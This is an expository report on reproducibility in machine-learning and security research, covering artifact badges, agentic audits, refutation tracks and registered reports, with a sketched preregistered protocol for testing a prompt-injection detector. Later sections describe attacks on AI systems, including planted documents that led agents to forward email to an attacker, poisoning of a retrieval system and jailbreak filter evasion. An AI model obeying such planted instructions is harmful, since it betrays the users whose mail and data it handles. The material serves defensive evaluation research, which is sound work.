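The team found code for 298 papers, or 40% of the sample. Of these artifacts, 56% did not run, and only 20% ran and gave the published results. Those 59 papers are about 8% of the whole sample. Another 4% ran but gave different results. The rest ran but, like one program that printed only "DONE!", lacked some input or output that the team needed for a comparison.

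These rates are weak evidence of how many of the papers were wrong. According to the published counts, the team could compare results from 70 artifacts with the papers, and 59 matched. Missing files and outdated software were far more common than contradicted results. Some of the other artifacts might have worked with more time, since a few models needed months of training.

Many of the papers would also have been difficult to reimplement, because 267 of the 744 did not describe their models' settings. The team warns in a footnote that rerunning code does not catch errors in it, because the errors carry over into the new result.

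### What artifact evaluation has changed

In artifact evaluation, a separate committee checks a paper's code and data, usually after acceptance. It awards badges to artifacts that are publicly available, that run, or that reproduce the paper's main results. Two smaller security conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, introduced such committees in 2017. USENIX Security followed in 2020, and all the leading security conferences now have some form of artifact evaluation.

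Olszewski and colleagues found no significant difference in how often authors shared code before and after 2020 (p = 0.068). This was a weak test of whether committees help, because USENIX Security was the only one of the four conferences that had a committee in those years. Artifacts submitted to the USENIX committee seemed to run more often than others, but there were too few for a statistical test. Authors with working code may have been more willing to submit it.

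A follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), made a better comparison. It covered 2,009 papers on all kinds of security from ACSAC and WiSec, which had committees to check artifacts, and from two similar conferences that did not. Only 3.9% of the papers had an artifact that reproduced the results. WiSec's artifacts did about as well as those from the conferences without committees. At ACSAC, where over 90% of artifacts eventually went through the committee, 40% ran, and those the committee had checked were more likely to run. Having a committee may therefore change little if few authors take part.

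USENIX Security has since made acceptance conditional on sharing code and data. For its 2026 meeting, the committee must be able to find the promised material in a permanent archive, unless the authors have given a convincing reason for not sharing it. Checks of whether the code runs and reproduces the results remain optional. IEEE S&P only "strongly encouraged" authors to share their artifacts in 2026, and NDSS also let authors decide whether to submit theirs.

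The table shows the artifacts that USENIX Security's committee checked, according to the public tracker page *USENIX Security*. It covers papers on all security topics.

| Year | Artifacts | Badge for running | Badge for reproduced results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 114 | 98 | 65 |
| 2023 | 140 | 119 | 96 |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 |

The conference introduced its sharing policy for 2025. That year, the number of artifacts with reproduced results rose by half, but their share fell from 70% to 38%. Many of the additional authors may not have applied for the optional badges, so the lower share does not mean that more artifacts failed.

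The rise at USENIX Security may not be typical. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, used software to find links to artifacts in almost 9,000 papers from the four leading conferences since 2000. Sharing increased steadily over that time. Recent policy changes did not consistently coincide with further increases, but they did coincide with a move to more stable hosting services.

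None of these badges requires anyone to try a new attack, so a masked defense with well-organized code could earn every one. IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process* lets authors choose which badges to apply for, and evaluators use the authors' instructions as a guide. The proposed experiments should take no more than a day, so authors have to design smaller versions of longer ones.

Artifact evaluation can still make later audits faster. The auditors of the ICLR 2018 defenses could have saved up to five sixths of their time, which they spent rebuilding the defenses, if the designers had provided complete working code.

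This benefit lasts only as long as the code works. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) describes a test of 97 artifacts that had earned a badge for reproduced results. About 12% were missing or incomplete, and another 23 needed special hardware or software. Of the remaining 62, the researchers got 43 to run within an hour. Three artifacts had stopped working only four months after their evaluation.

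### Automated audits

Baek and Pradel (2026) point out in *Artisan* that committees usually check only some papers, and only once, because artifact evaluation takes so much work. They built an AI agent to do some of that work, and at least one conference has tried such agents on its accepted papers.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes the reproducibility audit at STAI-X 2026. For each figure or table in their paper, authors stated which command reproduces it, what output to expect and which parts nobody else could reproduce. An agent then examined the code, ran it where possible and proposed questions for the authors. People decided which questions to send and whether the answers were good enough.

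The agent checked 133 figures and tables from 36 papers, and 85 of the checks failed. In 68 of those 85 cases, the audit found no reason to ask the authors for anything. A check can fail because the data are private, for example, or because the full experiment takes so long that the authors provide only a small demonstration. A failed check is therefore poor evidence that a claim is false. Of the 48 successful checks, 3 still called for a clarification or repair.

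The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and differences between code and paper. The authors responded, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20, although some results remained only partly reproduced. The authors had a strong reason to cooperate because the conference would not publish a paper with an open issue, whereas Carlini had no such leverage over Sabre's designers.

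Authors could also abuse the checklist. Dong and colleagues repeated audits with completed and blank checklists and found that the authors' answers influenced which code the agent ran and whether it requested changes. An author could therefore steer an agent away from a weak result by declaring it impossible to reproduce, and human reviewers would have to catch this.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents can reproduce papers on their own. They selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and specified one result to reproduce from each, along with a tolerance and a computing budget. Each of four agents tried every paper once. The table gives the best agent's success rate for each kind of release.

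| What the authors had released | Results reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Every agent failed on most papers, even with code, data and a trained model that the team had confirmed were available. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most did not fail for lack of computing power. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. These failures reflect the agents' limits more than problems with the papers, and the four models did not include the strongest ones available in 2026.

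People have done better at reimplementation. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the authors' code. Automated systems can also do much better on selected papers, as Jailbreak Foundry did with its 30 attacks.

A much larger exercise shows that a single attempt to reproduce a paper can be unreliable. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited people to reproduce ICML 2026 papers with coding agents over 19 days in July and August. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results.

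The 23% is not an error rate for ICML, because many tests were small and some materials were missing. Dong and colleagues report that the organizers withdrew one refutation after noticing it compared running times in different units.

### Automated attacks and false assurance

These agents mostly try to reproduce a paper's results. *AutoAdvExBench* gave agents the harder task of breaking defenses against adversarial examples. In results published in 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defenses written as exercises, but only 37% of real research defenses.

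The models also differed more on the real defenses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises, at 75% and 79%, but Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defenses and Opus 4 broke 30%. Both models are now old, and current ones would very probably break more than 37%, though how many more is uncertain. The April 2026 review of the field in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still used the 2025 figures and listed the gap between exercises and real defenses as an open problem.

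Reviewers could already use an AI agent to look for attacks on a defense. If the agent finds one, they can verify it without being experts by checking that the altered inputs stay within the threat model and that the defended model gets them wrong. A failed attack is much harder to interpret.

Suppose a conference receives 100 defenses, 20 robust and 80 weak, and an agent breaks 37% of the weak ones. About 50 weak defenses would remain alongside the 20 robust ones, so only 29% of the surviving defenses would be robust, compared with 20% before the test. If the agent broke 90% of the weak defenses, 8 would remain, and 71% of the survivors would be robust.

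Even the higher figure would fall if authors could use the same agent before submitting. They could keep changing a defense until the agent failed to break it, and the surviving defenses would tend to have weaknesses the agent can't find. In the 2020 audits, AutoAttack missed such a weakness in one defense, which a tailored attack then broke almost completely.

A conference could limit the false assurance by asking questions when an attack succeeds and giving the defense no credit when one fails. It could also publish how often the agent breaks known weak defenses of the same type, so that reviewers can estimate what a failed attack means.

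To run an automated attack, reviewers would need the code during review. USENIX required authors to make artifacts available to reviewers for its 2026 security conference, so reviewers there could have run one. But the conference also dropped major revisions, which left at most two weeks for supervised changes to accepted papers. That is enough time to narrow a claim, but probably not to repair a broken defense and attack it again.

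### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues explain in their 2025 essay that the large machine learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction or force a retraction when somebody finds a serious error in a published paper. They propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, probably starting with a pilot.

Researchers would submit papers that challenge published work, including their own. The conference would peer review these submissions on its usual schedule, and the criticized paper's authors could take part. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer this name to "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible while the conclusions drawn from it are misleading. The masked classifier with 85% accuracy is an example.

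They consider such a track more practical than trying to prevent every error, because reviewers have only a few weeks, and finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes longer. A critic could spend months on a published paper. Peer review would also give the criticism more authority than a blog post, so the original authors could not dismiss it as easily. It would protect those authors too, because unfounded accusations on social media can damage careers.

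An ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper claimed that condensing training data into a small artificial dataset could protect the privacy of that data. Carlini and others replied that the method gave no better privacy than a simple baseline and did worse than a standard technique. They also argued that the paper's proof assumed more than it proved. Neither the award nor the review process had a formal procedure for considering the reply.

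Formally publishing refutations could give more weight to mistaken ones, like the one with mismatched units. The criticized authors are well placed to spot such errors, but they also have an interest in blocking or delaying a correct refutation. A conference could let them respond without giving them a vote.

The track would also draw on the same overworked reviewers. This is a bigger problem for disputes about what a fair test would be than for broken defenses, because a successful attack is easy to check.

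A track devoted to refutations could also distort the published record. If it accepted only audits that broke a defense, readers could not use it to estimate how many defenses fail. It might also reward weak testing, because authors could publish a badly tested defense and later get a second paper for breaking it. Conferences could reduce both problems by accepting confirmations too and by asking authors who break their own defense why they did not run the decisive test before publishing it.

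Researchers can already publish refutations in the main tracks. Tramèr and colleagues did so at NeurIPS, where they broke thirteen defenses in one paper and drew general lessons from them. But reviewers would probably find an attack on one little-known defense much less interesting, even if other researchers were relying on that defense.

### What NeurIPS has adopted

NeurIPS has adopted a related but narrower idea by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for the first time in 2026. The challenge began at ICLR in 2018, inviting researchers to reproduce published results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) says that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. NeurIPS also welcomes studies that extend a claim to new settings, so a new attack on a published defense could qualify.

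NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the conference's reproducibility track as an experiment. The journal TMLR must first accept a study, and a committee then checks mainly whether it fits the track. The papers will be presented at the conference's Sydney location, but not in Atlanta or Paris. They belong to TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS.

The call covers papers published in top machine learning conferences and journals since 2025, so it excludes audits of older defenses and may exclude audits of papers from security conferences. The track gives the criticized authors no formal role. It also does not attach the result to the original paper, so a reader who finds a defense in the NeurIPS proceedings could miss a later study that breaks it.

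### Who is rewarded for checking

Most of the new rewards go to authors who make their work easy to check. USENIX Security gives them badges and, for outstanding artifacts, a Distinguished Artifact Award. The evaluators work anonymously and must keep their reviews confidential, so an evaluator who suspects that an attack is too weak cannot publish that concern as part of the evaluation. At most conferences, the artifact evaluation committee also does not influence whether the paper is accepted.

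Independent auditors can publish their findings, but the work takes a lot of labor and computing. Olszewski and colleagues needed about eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing for their 2023 study. NeurIPS acknowledges that reproducibility studies do poorly when reviewers look for novelty, and presents the new track as a way to make them more worthwhile.

When researchers aren't rewarded for publishing corrections, known errors can go uncorrected in the literature. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a paper had compared its new training method with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher described the mistake only on Twitter and said the field would not value a publication about it.

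## Registered reports and review before results are known

Badges and refutation tracks come into play after authors have picked their tests and seen the results. In a registered report, a journal or conference decides whether to publish a study before anyone has run it. The format has two stages:

1. The authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal gives "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish the paper however the results turn out.
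2. The authors run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers now check only whether the authors followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly.

The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists. After Stage 1, authors can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but they may add unplanned analyses.

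Two other practices look similar but offer less protection. In preregistration without review, authors put a dated plan in a public registry, but no reviewer has to approve it and no journal promises to publish the result. In results-blind review, authors finish the study first, and reviewers then judge the paper without seeing the results. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommends results-blind review for research on search engines and similar systems.

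| Format | Reviewers can change the experiment before it runs | Acceptance in principle before reviewers see results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paper | No | No |
| Preregistration without review | No | No |
| Results-blind review | No | Yes |
| Registered report | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a defense's designers plan to test it against an adaptive attacker who gets only ten attempts. If they submit the plan as a registered report, reviewers can ask for a thousand attempts before the test begins. In results-blind review, reviewers can also object to the limit, but the designers have already run the test, and designers whose defense failed may never have submitted a paper.

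Researchers don't use the terms "preregistration" and "registered report" consistently. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) assumes that reviewers check a preregistered plan, while *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) treats preregistration and registered reports as the same thing. If a paper is described as preregistered, therefore, no one outside the research team may have reviewed its plan.

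### Evidence from psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but researchers chose their own format. A team that doubts an effect has more to gain from guaranteed publication than a team that expects a clear success, so registered reports may test less likely hypotheses. This difference, rather than the format, could explain some of the gap.

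The 96% is suspicious even without a comparison. If a share *t* of the tested hypotheses are true, studies detect a real effect with probability *w*, and they report a false one with probability α, the share of positive results should be

$$t\,w + (1-t)\,\alpha$$

Without selective publication or flexible analysis, the expected share of positive results can't exceed the studies' statistical power (*w*), as long as the false positive rate (α) is smaller than *w*. To reach 96%, psychologists would need to test almost only true hypotheses, with studies that hardly ever miss a real effect. If half the hypotheses were true, *w* were 80% and α were 5% (invented values), the share would be 42.5%.

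An older comparison comes from parapsychology, where most scientists expect no real effects. *Registered reports* examined 60 papers and found significant results in 66 of 232 tests in ordinary papers (28.4%) and 11 of 131 in registered ones (8.4%). If the effects don't exist, about 5% of honestly conducted tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The 95% confidence interval for registered reports (4.0% to 16.8%) includes 5%, but the interval for ordinary papers does not.

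To test whether registered reports were dull or badly designed, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues had 353 researchers rate 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers (*Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*, Center for Open Science, 2021). Half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and half covered similar topics in the same journals. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind in random order and rated the methods before seeing the results.

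Registered reports had higher average ratings than ordinary papers on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigor of the methods and analysis but slight for novelty, where ordinary papers may have been just as good.

The matching reduces self-selection bias but does not remove it. A researcher may save the most carefully planned project for a registered report and publish a quicker one as an ordinary paper. Soderberg and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and would like to see a randomized trial. The Center for Open Science also promotes the format, which could bias the study. Ratings are opinions about quality, so the study does not show that the findings would replicate.

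### Two workshops at NeurIPS

Machine learning researchers tried the format at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021, after a small trial in computer vision. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) argued that authors felt pressure to beat the best published score and left out negative results, so other groups wasted time repeating the same failures. Authors would submit a plan without results, present it at the workshop and publish the full study later.

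The first workshop led to 23 finished papers, listed in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. At least one accepted plan, which its author presented as a talk, has no paper in that volume.

The second workshop did much worse. Its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted plans, but the published volume contains only three studies, according to *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), an entry in the computer science paper database dblp. The authors had about six and a half months between acceptance and the deadline for results. The other seven results are missing from the volume despite in-principle acceptance, which guarantees publication only if the authors finish. Some may have appeared elsewhere.

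The series appears to have ended there, and the organizers do not seem to have given a reason. In 2021 they had reported requests to repeat the first workshop. The series may have ended because authors who had already presented their plan at NeurIPS had little more to gain from a results paper in a workshop volume.

### A robustness study with a plan

One of the 23 finished studies shows what registration can and cannot do for robustness tests. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum*, Liu, Li and Chen (2020) suspected that three features of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, would make image classifiers harder to fool. Their plan named the datasets, two gradient attacks, the limits on changes to each pixel and several checks for gradient masking.

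The results did not support the hypothesis, and the team published them as a negative result. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the cerebellum model had 4.9% accuracy under the stronger attack, while an ordinary network had 0%.

The final paper lists three changes to the plan. The researchers processed images in larger batches, tested wider networks and skipped the check for gradient masking because they had found no considerable improvement. Skipping the check is reasonable for most of the results, since masking makes a model look better, not worse. But on CIFAR-10, with image changes of up to 8/255, accuracy under attack rose from 15.4% for the ordinary network to 36.1% for the cerebellum model, and masking could have caused that rise. A simpler version without two of the model's three features reached 33.8%, so the rise is weak evidence that those two features help. The appendix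 also gives an attack step ten times larger than the planned one. This difference is missing from the list of changes and may be a misprint.

When Liu and colleagues processed one image at a time, the model unexpectedly kept higher accuracy on MNIST against the multi-step attack (95.2% at a limit of 0.1) than against the weaker single-step attack (89.0%). Their plan had listed this pattern as a warning sign to look for. They suspected that their attack settings were wrong for this case but lacked the resources to tune them.

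The researchers put the 95.2% figure in an appendix because it went beyond the registered plan. In an ordinary paper, it might have been the headline result for a new defense. Registration kept this doubtful number out of the main results, but it didn't ensure that anyone ran the check.

### Security and software engineering

Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. The International Fuzzing Workshop has used registered reports since 2022, in partnership with the journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (TOSEM). The committee accepted seven of nine plans for the first edition, described in the Internet Society's *Proceedings of FUZZING 2022* (2022). At Stage 2, an artifact committee helps check whether authors followed their plans. The organizers hoped the format would reduce "the temptation to overclaim". Google offered authors computing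 resources and its testing platform.

The trial has continued, and the International Fuzzing Workshop's *FUZZING'26* lists eight registered reports for the February 2026 meeting. One proposes MES, a defense for ordinary software rather than AI systems, which suppresses memory errors to stop attackers from finding bugs by fuzzing. The workshop's announcements list accepted plans rather than finished studies, so they give no completion rate to compare with NeurIPS.

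Authors who finish can get a full journal article, which may help explain why this trial has outlasted the one at NeurIPS. The workshop treats the plan as a minimum, so authors may add experiments or improve their technique if they explain the changes. They keep their acceptance even if a rival publishes in the meantime, but lose it if they miss the final deadline without an extension.

In *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, Massacci (2026) argues for going further at the large software engineering conferences, though this is only a suggestion so far. Authors would first publish a reviewed proposal, and in the following year anyone could submit a report on the results. For defenses, this would let independent attackers test a design before its creators had published any score they would want to protect.

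### Preregistered attacks and defenses in 2026

No conference or journal appears to have run a registered-report trial specifically for attacks on AI systems, or defenses against them, in 2025 or 2026. Several researchers have preregistered such studies on their own. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) urges conferences to require preregistration, or at least ask authors to justify not preregistering, and suggests separate tracks for registered studies.

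One of the most detailed examples is *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a study of attackers who plant false documents in a system that answers questions about building rules. The researchers froze their plan on October 4, 2026, before the first attack, and published a digital fingerprint of it so readers could detect later edits. They then added at least 16 dated amendments. One, from October 7, set the attacker's budget at five passages per target and added a second attack to the main statistical tests. Readers can see when the plan changed, but no outside reviewer judged whether earlier results had influenced the changes.

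*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), on attacks that tamper with a chatbot's conversation history, also has a preregistered plan and a public list of amendments. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, registered 115 comparisons before testing six defenses for AI agents with long-term memory. A registered plan does not prevent programming errors, and one in the memory tool distorted other experiments in an earlier version of that paper. The current version replaces those experiments.

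Registering predictions can make mistakes easier to see. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) is about forecasting a model's failures, not attacking it. Its researchers registered predictions before examining data from real use. The paper reports that one registered figure should have been 267.7 incidents per 100,000 responses instead of 74, and that the mistake had favored the researchers' own method. Readers can compare the two versions because the original is still public.

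None of these plans comes with a promise of publication. Someone who preregistered a defense in 2026 and then broke it could still leave the result unpublished.

### A plan for testing a prompt-injection detector

Narisetty and colleagues come close to a registered report in one respect. They set out a protocol for attacking rule-based defenses of AI agents before any results are known. If the defenses hold against a strong adaptive attack, they would conclude that these defenses are better than earlier ones, and if the defenses fail, that the field has repeated its mistake. However, no journal has agreed in advance to publish the result.

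The table shows how designers could turn such a protocol into a registered report. All details and numbers are invented. The detector reads each outside document before an AI agent does and blocks any that seem to contain a prompt injection.

| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker writes one document of up to 500 words, knows how the detector works and sees whether it blocks the document, but cannot change the user's request |
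| Detector | One frozen version that blocks at most 1% of 1,000 harmless documents |
| Models | Two agents built on downloadable models, plus one on a commercial model |
| Judge | Logs show whether the agent carried out the attacker's task in a simulated mailbox; two people settle unclear cases |
| Random test | 300 attacks drawn independently from a stated collection |
| Adaptive test | Two outside teams attack 20 goals, each with 120 hours of work and 10,000 queries |
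| Stopping rule | A team finishes a goal when one attack works in at least three of five repeats; otherwise it continues until its budget runs out |
| Publication | The conference publishes the paper even if a team breaks the detector, and the abstract gives the highest success rate |

The limit on how many harmless documents the detector may block matters because a detector that blocked everything would pass every security test. The stopping rule prevents designers from ending the test while the detector still looks good. Guaranteed publication removes their main reason to avoid a strong test.

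Independent testing takes the most labor. If each team spent 120 hours per defense, roughly what Tramèr and colleagues may have spent in 2020, assigning two teams to each of 75 defense papers would take 18,000 hours, or about ten person-years. A conference would probably have to start with a few papers.

### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose all 300 random attacks fail. If the true success rate for attacks from this collection is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

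$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The designers could then report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of attacks from the collection succeed. This bound holds only if the 300 attacks are independent. If they were minor variations on ten templates, and each template always succeeded or always failed, the designers would have only ten trials, and the bound would be 26%.

The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from that collection. Let *Q* be the distribution of random attacks, *T* the set of attacks the threat model permits, and *s*(*x*) the chance that attack *x* succeeds. The random test estimates an average over *Q*, while an adaptive attacker looks for the maximum over *T*:

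$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[s(x)] \le 0.01 \quad\text{is compatible with}\quad \max_{x\in T} s(x) = 1$$

For example, the detector might miss every attack written in one unusual style. If one in 10,000 attacks in the collection uses that style, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of including none of them.

The choice of attack can greatly affect how strong a defense appears. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a filter model that protects a small open language model from jailbreaks. The filter reduced the success rate of one automated search from 74% to 3%. A different kind of search, with a thirtieth of the budget, succeeded 19% of the time.

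More trials do not solve this problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a program that filtered a model's output leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks, while every defense that relied on the model to protect itself failed. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on the filter's failure rate would be about 0.02%. But they were not independent, because one AI attacker wrote all the attacks and learned from its failures. A different attacker might succeed with an attack that this one never tried. The result is still good evidence that the filter is hard to break.

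The plan can therefore state in advance which conclusions the designers may draw:

| Random test | Outside teams | Conclusion the designers may report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 succeed | Neither team succeeds | Under 1% for the collection; two teams found no break within their budgets |
| 0 of 300 succeed | One team achieves 8 of 20 goals | Under 1% for the collection; an adaptive attacker can break the detector |
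| 12 of 300 succeed | Neither team succeeds | About 4% for the collection (95% interval 2% to 7%); the teams missed attacks that work |

In the last case, the random attacks did better than people who could have used the same attacks, so the adaptive test was too weak.

### Planning an attack that nobody has invented

The protocol fixes the attacker's powers, budget and judge but leaves the attack open. A good adaptive attack depends on what the attacker learns along the way, so nobody can write it down in advance, and designers who did would know which attack to prepare for. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) asks designers to make a "best-effort attempt" to adapt attacks to their defense. Reviewers can't easily verify effort from a finished paper, but they can check whether outside teams used 120 hours each.

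Some details can wait for a dated amendment. In the study of poisoned building rules, the researchers chose the three cases for their third attack on October 21, before generating any false documents for it. If designers want to repair the detector after a team breaks it, they could describe the repair in the paper, but the repaired detector would need a new adaptive test.

Registered reports still depend on expert reviewers. If Stage 1 reviewers approve a plan to test a defense with ten attacks that all miss the same weakness, the conference has promised to publish a weak test. An expert who spots the problem at Stage 1 can have it fixed before the experiment, which is an advantage over ordinary review. But if no expert sees the plan, registration may make matters worse, because Stage 2 reviewers are not supposed to reject a paper for a flaw in an approved design.

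### Models that change during the study

The protocol includes two downloadable models in case the commercial model becomes unavailable between the two stages of review. The protocol could also give a rule for choosing which version of the commercial model to test, instead of naming a specific version.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a form of preregistration for research that uses language models to label data. Researchers develop their procedure on existing models, register it, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model did not exist when they registered the procedure, they can't have tuned their prompts to get a desired answer from it. The plan must define eligible models precisely enough for an outsider to check, for instance by company, price and minimum test score.

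Researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks in which the correct answer was that there was no effect. In one task, the models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the false effect did not recur on the next model 73.9% of the time in this task and 72.7% in the other. In a preregistered test, six of seven misleading combinations stopped working on the next model. With only seven cases, the true share could be from about 42% to nearly 100%.

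Thomas and colleagues did not study attacks or defenses, but their rule would stop designers from adjusting a detector until it happened to work with one agent. A new model might also resist the attacks on its own, so the outside teams should attack it with and without the detector. The plan also needs a fallback in case no eligible model appears within, say, six months.

### The cost in time

A second review stage need not add much time. If the experiments take three months, a full review takes four and a Stage 2 check takes one, an ordinary paper accepted at the first attempt takes seven months and a registered report takes eight. A journal with rolling review would also remove the wait for a submission deadline.

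The greater drawback is that the results come later. In this example, researchers writing an ordinary paper can post their results online after three months, while those writing a registered report have nothing to post until the seventh. The delay is a serious problem for somebody who finds a dangerous weakness in a widely used system.

A researcher with a working attack has little need for a registered report, because other people can check the attack directly. Registration is more useful when a paper claims a success rate or ranks several attacks, since authors could otherwise choose the judge or number of attempts that gives the best result. It would also suit audits, because a team that registered a list of defenses before attacking them could publish results for those that held up as well as those that failed. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes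 a similar effort by biologists who repeated important cancer experiments. The journal *eLife* reviewed all their replication plans before the work began.

### Room for unexpected findings

Researchers also worry that a fixed plan would discourage exploration. In interviews for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), one participant said it can be hard to know the best measure of performance in advance. Another, who liked preregistration, doubted it could have accommodated an earlier analysis that led to important insights about language models.

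Registered reports allow unplanned experiments as long as readers can tell them from the planned ones, and such experiments can be essential in security research. In one of Leong's tests, a planted document told AI agents to send copies of emails to an attacker. Three commercial models never did so in 40 runs each, which would put an upper bound of about 7% on the attack's success rate for each model under those conditions. But the user had asked only for a draft, and the models hardly ever sent any email. When the user asked them to send the email in an exploratory follow-up, the attack succeeded in 20 of 20 runs for one model, 5 of 20 for another and 6 of 20 for the third.
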